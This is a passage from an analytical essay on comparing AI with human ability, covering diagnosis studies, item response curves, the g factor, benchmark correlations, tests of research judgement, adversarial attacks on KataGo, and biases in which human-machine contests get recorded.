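Doctors have more measurable room for improvement. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that October. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

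The physicians were generalists with access to reference materials. Those in Microsoft's 2025 study had no such access and averaged 20 per cent. The materials may explain some of the physicians' higher score here, but a gap of 47 points remained. That gap measures the machine's lead over competent generalists, not over the best possible human opinion, since a hospital would bring in a cardiologist or an expert on tropical infections if a hard case needed one. But nobody is an expert in everything, so a single system with every specialist's knowledge could plausibly beat any individual doctor.

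A system that scores 83 per cent can gain at most 17 points, however intelligent it becomes. And a correct diagnosis helps patients only if it changes what their doctors do, so identifying every incurable disease perfectly would save few lives until somebody found treatments.

### Thirty-three points

The benefit of additional ability also depends on how close somebody already is to succeeding. Take an item response curve that rises from 10 to 90 per cent over 50 IQ points, the typical width that the LessWrong contributor assumed. Its slope is 2 × ln 9 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.088 per point, so going from a 5 per cent chance of success to an even chance takes

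ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.088 ≈ 33 points

Many projects need several things to go right. The last column assumes ten such steps, each independent of the others.

| Ability compared with the difficulty of the task | Chance of one success | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 67 points below | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
| 33 points below | 5% | Almost 0 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.1% |
| 33 points above | 95% | 60% |
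| 67 points above | 99.7% | 97% |

On the single task, the first 33-point increase in ability barely raises the success rate, the next two raise it by 45 percentage points each, and the last barely raises it. On the ten-step project, nearly all the gain comes after ability has reached the difficulty of each step. If the best person alive were at the middle row, everyone would nearly always fail the project, so ability would appear to make no difference across the entire human range. A machine only 33 points (2.2 SD) better than that person would succeed more often than not.

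So Chollet's observation could be correct about people and still lead to the wrong forecast for AI. But the same curve can also support his view. On tasks that competent people already complete 99.7 per cent of the time, a superhuman machine may be cheaper or faster, but it can't be noticeably more successful.

### Where nobody has found a ceiling

Mathematics seems to have no ceiling like the draw that perfect play produces in draughts, because solving one problem leaves harder ones. Circumstances also hold a thinker back least in mathematics, which requires little beyond a library, a computer and time. The best mathematicians had all three, yet the Riemann hypothesis remained unproved until November 2026, when, as Williams reported, a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's Claude models. If their surroundings had been what held them back, as Chollet's argument implies,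 a new kind of mind should not have made so much difference.

The machines won through repeated attempts as well as ability. If each independent attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, it takes about 250 attempts to have an even chance of solving a problem, compared with about 14 if the chance is 5 per cent. A developer can pay for thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed, provided a computer can check each proof.

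Adding people helps much less when nobody can tell which answer is best. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess against "the world", a team of tens of thousands who voted on each move after four strong players had made suggestions, and he won. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the game to illustrate how greater ability can be worth a vast number of extra people. But the team also combined its abilities poorly. Somebody on it may well have seen the best move each time, but the others had no way of knowing who.

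### When intelligence has to wait

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a general way to think about these differences in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker and the same land and machinery. Amodei suggests similarly asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much a little more intelligence would add if everything else stayed the same. The gain can be zero when another input is missing, as when an air force adds pilots after running out of planes.

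Amodei lists several things that may slow or limit what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data may not exist, and chaotic systems like the weather stay unpredictable. Laws and habits prevent people from doing some things, and physics rules out others. Unlike Chollet, Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by designing better experiments.

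Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for experiments. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take six years, a speed-up of only 1.7 times. If it also chose experiments so well that half as many were enough, the project would take three years, a speed-up of 3.3 times. Most of that speed-up depends on needing fewer experiments, and nobody can calculate in advance how many a cleverer scientist could do without.

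Amodei guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. One of his reasons is that scientists have sometimes had what they needed for a discovery for decades without noticing. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Such cases suggest that returns to intelligence in biology are higher than the slowness of experiments implies. But they are easy to find in hindsight, and nobody keeps a list of the insights that would have led nowhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to speed up science enormously, though less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computer science.

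Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and institutions change than on what AI can do. They think this even though they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which would make the recent results in mathematics a poor guide to how well AI will do in management or politics.

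Institutions can be slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall that in 2020 the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced the final trial results, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A better vaccine design would not have shortened that wait.

Unlike Chollet's limit, this one is on how quickly the world uses a capable system, not on how capable the system can become. It also affects some users much more than others. A hospital needs regulators, insurers and staff to agree before it changes how it treats patients. An AI company needs hardly anyone's permission to have its models work on its own software, so institutions will probably slow AI research much less than medicine.

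## What differences between people leave out

Forecasts that count in SDs treat the ability of a person or a machine as one quantity. For people this is a reasonable shortcut, because someone who does well on one mental test usually does well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains this pattern. *What Is IQ?* (Kovacs and Conway, 2019) notes that the pattern holds even for tests that seem to have nothing in common, such as finding synonyms and putting shapes together.

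### What g measures

To measure g, psychologists give many people many tests and look for the weighted total that captures as much as possible of the differences between them. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the best total captures this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If twelve tests all correlate with each other at 0.45, a single general factor accounts for about 50 per cent of the variance in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual range for people as 40 to 60 per cent. At a correlation of 0.45, people who score 2 SD above the mean on one test average 0.9 SD above it on another. An employer can therefore learn something about a programmer from a vocabulary test, which is the best reason for putting people on a single scale.

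The calculation of g uses only the differences between people, so g describes a population and not a mind. Suppose each test score is the sum of attention, which every test requires, and a skill that only that test requires. If people vary equally in both, any two tests have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose a school then admits only pupils who concentrate well, which halves the SD of attention. Among those pupils the correlation falls to 0.2, and g's share of the variance on nine tests falls from 56 per cent to 29, even though their minds work exactly as they did before.

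In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance*, Schmiedek et al. (2020) looked for g within individuals by giving 101 young adults nine tasks on about 100 days. If g were a single resource that rose and fell, a good day for memory should also have been a good day for speed. After removing the effects of practice, the researchers found that g was much weaker within people than between them. For almost all the tasks, using correlations between people to predict how someone would do on a given day worked no better than guessing that person's own average.

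Kovacs and Conway explain g as a bottleneck. Nearly every test requires executive processes, which keep attention on the task and hold information in mind. If these processes fail half the time, a person's scores on all these tests fall by half. If they fail 2 per cent of the time, the scores depend almost entirely on specific skills. This would explain why abilities correlate less among more able people. On this view, g resembles socioeconomic status, an index that summarises income, education and occupation without causing any of them.

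Other psychologists still think g is a real cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* objects that a century of research has produced no agreement on where g comes from, and that g provides no clues about how the cognitive system is built. Either way, the correlations between human abilities reflect how people vary, and give no reason to expect a machine's abilities to rise together.

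### Do AI scores share a common factor?

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and this correlation is stronger than in people. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. A model's score on a coding test therefore predicts its score on a science test nearly as well as its score on another coding test.

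Several groups have run the psychologists' calculation on models instead of people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) covers the largest such study, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in its review of earlier work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used more recent models.

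| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at several settings) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

However, the samples mix old models with new ones, which makes the correlations higher because later models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability very well among children aged 4 to 16, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling, but it predicts almost nothing among ten-year-olds. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variance in models' scores on the common factor.

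It is less clear how much of the factor would remain among models of the same age. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Krakauer instead grouped the models by release period. On four benchmarks, the common factor captured 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released after September 2024. Four models are too few for the second figure to mean much, since unrelated scores would typically give about 60 per cent by chance.

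Zhu also tested how much a single number leaves out. An average of a model's other scores predicted 77 per cent of the variance on benchmarks of professional and office work, and three factors predicted 81 per cent. One number therefore summarises well how existing models differ, but this doesn't show that it can compare models with people, who vary in different ways.

### Does every gain have to be paid for?

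Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The essay's title refers to a weak second factor. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this did not automatically make its models excellent at mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on training material for particular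 industries, though that spending could also produce skills that carry over to other work.

The difference between a deep and a contingent world matters for any forecast that assumes AI moves up the human scale in all abilities together. In a deep world, a model that gains 1 SD in mathematics should also gain something in management. In a contingent world, it gains nothing in management until a developer pays for that too, so progress stays broad only while developers keep paying for it. To tell the two apart, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something so unusual that no developer can have trained for it, but outsiders don't know what developers trained for.

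### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence on philosophical grounds. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. Someone can always build a formula that scores a system's intelligence at 3.56, but someone else can build an equally plausible formula that gives a very different score.

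Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in practical judgement, while a person scores 60 and 70. If intelligence is measured as a weighted average of the two scores, the model ranks higher only if mathematics gets more than about 46 per cent of the weight. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the ranking even if the scores stay the same.

One reply is that abilities correlate, so most sensible weightings rank people in nearly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that this correlation is a fact about humans. Skill at IQ-test puzzles may go along with wider abilities in humans, but a machine's score on those puzzles doesn't establish that it has those abilities. They add that, by the same reasoning, one absurd error doesn't prove low intelligence. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has a blind spot, but so do humans, who fall for optical illusions.

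A better reply is that a system that beats a person at every task comes out ahead under any weighting of the tasks. In the discussion of a forum post, *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, one reader expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a graph with one line would describe the change well enough. The post's main example is now out of date. A Google model asked for a text of exactly 269 words wrote 401, but another reader then found that OpenAI's o3 got the length right.

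The philosophical objection is strongest for systems that, like current ones, are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. It is weaker against the claim that AI could eventually outperform people at every task. But it undermines statements such as "this model is 2 SD above the average human" unless they name the task.

### Sixty per cent on a test of research judgement

The abilities of AI systems can be very uneven. They have settled mathematical problems that no mathematician had been able to settle, but choosing which research to do seems to be much harder for them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a Claude model. They then showed other models 92 pairs of these proposals and asked which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers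 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

With 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20, so even the best model's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. An earlier model in the same series had solved ten long-standing open problems that August.

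The human figure needs careful interpretation too. When researchers first scored the proposals on their own, their agreement with others was only 53 per cent. It rose to 68 per cent after Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and kept only the judgements they felt sure about, and to 77 per cent for pairs of proposals in which one had scored at least two points higher out of five. The experts clearly beat the models on the pairs in the test, but these are the pairs that experts agree on most easily.

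The score also measures agreement and not correctness. Suppose each researcher and each of the test's answers picks the truly better proposal with the same probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, so p ≈ 0.87

A perfect judge would score only 87 per cent on the test, and a model that scores 60 per cent would be right about 64 per cent of the time. If the researchers share a fashionable but mistaken view, a model that correctly rejects it loses marks. Those lost marks seem unlikely to explain scores near 50 per cent, but they mean that the test could not be used to identify a model with much better judgement than its authors' colleagues.

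Reports from users fit the low scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

Among people, a correlation of 0.45 would put mathematicians who are 5 SD above average at 2.25 SD above average in judgement, so we would expect them to do better than chance. People's abilities are uneven too, which lends some support to comparing AI with them. Kovacs and Conway report that this unevenness is greatest at the highest levels of ability, and some brilliant mathematicians run departments badly. But the gaps in AI profiles are larger, and they occur where experience with people would not lead us to expect them.

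Gaps between people and AI can also close suddenly. When the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 came out in 2026, people could solve every one of its games, and no leading AI model scored above 1 per cent. Later that year GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software adapted to it. R&D World reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels it completed. The gap in research judgement may close suddenly too. TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research judgement, showed a trend steep enough to bring a forecast of superintelligence forward by more than a year. However, research proposals don't provide the clear feedback that the games did.

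### Fourteen games out of fifteen

A program can be far stronger than any human on average and still lose reliably to an amateur. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games, even though KataGo was playing well above the level of the best professionals. Amateurs could easily beat the new program.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, then learned to exploit the same weakness and won 14 games out of 15 against KataGo without a computer's help. If those games were the only evidence, the Elo formula would place him

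400 × log₁₀(14) ≈ 460 points

above KataGo, and so far above every professional in the world. The formula can't cope because the results go round in a circle. Professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the special program, the special program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No list of ratings can put those four in order.

An average score hides such a weakness because it rarely matters in normal play. If the kind of position that exposes the weakness came up in one ordinary game in 10,000, fixing it would raise KataGo's average score by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent who knows how to create that position can do so in nearly every game.

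The flaw has been hard to repair. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine and Gleave, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already given it extra training on the kind of positions that had fooled it, but a newly trained attacker still won 91 per cent of games. Attackers won 81 per cent against a version put through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and 78 per cent against one with a different neural network design. The defences did help against attacks that researchers already knew about.

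People have weaknesses too, and a computer that played millions of games against one professional might find flaws in that person's play, though no one has tried this. But a professional who lost twice to the same trick would be looking for it in the third game. KataGo does not learn during a match, so it keeps losing in the same way until its developers retrain it, and every copy has the same flaw.

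For most uses of AI, the average is the right thing to measure. A hospital wants to know how many diagnoses a system gets right, and its patients are not trying to fool the system. In security, fraud and war, opponents look for the cases a system handles worst, so the number of standard deviations it scores above the human mean is close to useless as a measure of safety.

### One person, a committee, a society

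Differences in ability between people also don't show how many superhuman AIs there could be. Training a doctor takes more than a decade, and training the next one takes just as long, but a developer who has trained a model can copy it in minutes. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take about 13 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The supply of chips then limits how many copies can run.

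The value of the extra copies depends on how they work together. The simplest arrangement is a committee, which answers a question by majority vote. If every member is right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a large committee is almost never wrong. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The last column assumes that all the members give the same answer on half of the questions.

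| Members | Right, if mistakes are unrelated | Right, if members always agree on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | 80% |

In the last column, adding more copies beyond about a hundred members makes almost no difference. A committee of people with different training could do better than a million copies of an equally able model. Human committees don't always do better, since their members defer to each other. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, teams of specialists rank below the best individuals.

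Besides voting, the members of a society work on different problems, share what they find and check each other's results. Copies of an AI model have some advantages here. One model can already answer questions on more subjects than any person can, so there is less need to search for a colleague with the right expertise, and developers can give every copy what one of them has learned. But the copies still have to be coordinated. A group of 1,000 people or programs has nearly 500,000 possible pairs of members, and somebody has to decide who talks to whom.

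Speed is a different advantage from numbers. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, then even 10,000 workers can finish it only

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,000) ≈ 10 times

as fast as one. Workers who each think 50 times as fast speed up the consecutive steps as well, so a project that consists only of thinking goes 50 times as fast. At that speed, which Greenblatt assumes for the point of full automation, a 40-hour working week takes 48 minutes. No human organisation can buy this, because hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster.

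Comparing AI with the best individual is still defensible. It suits a task that one mind does in one sitting, such as a game of chess, and it separates ability from spending. When OpenAI puts 10,000 agents on one problem, the result partly reflects its budget. But people also work in groups, so a fair comparison has to count groups on both sides. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis together, through journals, seminars and students, for more than 160 years before a mathematician working with a company's AI models solved it. The human side of the comparison therefore now includes some AI as well.

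### Learning from people

The LessWrong contributor who converted compute into IQ points expected AI progress to slow after passing the human range, because language models first learn from text people wrote. Copying good work is easier than inventing better work, and there is no text by a much more capable species for the models to copy.

Imitating humans gives a head start. When DeepMind developed the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, it also trained the same kind of network on human games for comparison. The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours.

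A model trained to imitate people can become somewhat better than they are. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. When it always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most popular move in a position is often better than the one a typical player makes. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 showed no such clear advantage over them, probably because their choices were less varied. Even a gain of 500 points would leave a model trained on beginners' games far below a grandmaster.

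Predicting a text can also take more knowledge than its writer had. To predict the result in a chemist's report, a model has to work out what the chemist only had to observe and write down. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore know a great deal that no human knows. It is less clear how much of this knowledge a real model would gain, because it can reduce its errors in many ways that are easier than discovering new chemistry.

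Training on checkable answers removes the dependence on human examples because it strengthens any method that leads to a correct answer, even one no person could have found. This is how AlphaGo Zero surpassed a similar system trained on human games, and it probably explains why progress in mathematics did not slow at the level of the best mathematicians.

A company could also train models on researchers' preferences between proposals, like those *TASTE* collects, but this would reward agreement with those researchers. A model could become as good as they are, and perhaps somewhat better by averaging out their individual mistakes. To improve much further, it would need to learn which proposals succeeded, which can take years and a lot of computing to find out. So the expected slowdown above the human level is plausible for judgement, taste and management, but already looks wrong for mathematics.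 Many jobs involve both kinds of task, and the part whose results can't be checked will probably limit how fast AI improves at them.

### Which contests people hold

The record of contests between machines and people is a biased sample of tasks. As a commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out, people hold contests only where both sides have a chance. The record therefore omits tasks that one side would obviously win, and it makes machines' typical passage through the range of human ability look slower than it is.

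Suppose AI enters the human range on the same number of new tasks every year. It crosses half of them in 2 years and the other half in 40, so the average crossing takes 21 years. At any given moment, though, the slow tasks make up

40 / (40 + 2) ≈ 95 per cent

of those where people and machines are evenly enough matched to be worth comparing, because each slow task stays in that state 20 times as long. Someone who picked tasks from among the live contests would find an average crossing time of 38 years. Chess was a live contest for half a century and became famous as one. Multiplication hardly was, since computers went from not existing to beating everybody within a few years, and it is missing from AI Impacts' list.

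Another bias works in the opposite direction, because a list of finished crossings leaves out every task on which AI has entered the human range but not yet passed the top of it. If AI reached the bottom of the range on a task in 2016, a list made in 2026 can include that task only if the crossing took ten years or less. Recent crossings on the list will therefore look fast even if crossings in general have not sped up, which is a reason for caution in comparing the three years for naming objects in photographs with the 49 for chess.

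Benchmarks have the same problem in a stronger form, because their designers look at current models when choosing questions. *General capability*, an essay on why AI progress has no good vertical axis, argues that this selection partly shapes even the combined indices. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the top models do badly also attract more attention. A reader who follows only the newest benchmarks will always see AI start behind people and catch up quickly, whatever happens on other tasks.

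For some purposes, the tasks on which people and AI still compete are the right ones to study. An employer deciding between a person and a machine, for example, wants to know how much longer that competition will last. For a forecast about cognitive work in general, it would be better to choose the tasks before knowing how AI does on them. GDPval comes closer to this than chess or ARC-AGI-3 because OpenAI chose its occupations by their share of the economy, although it covers only work that people can do on a computer.
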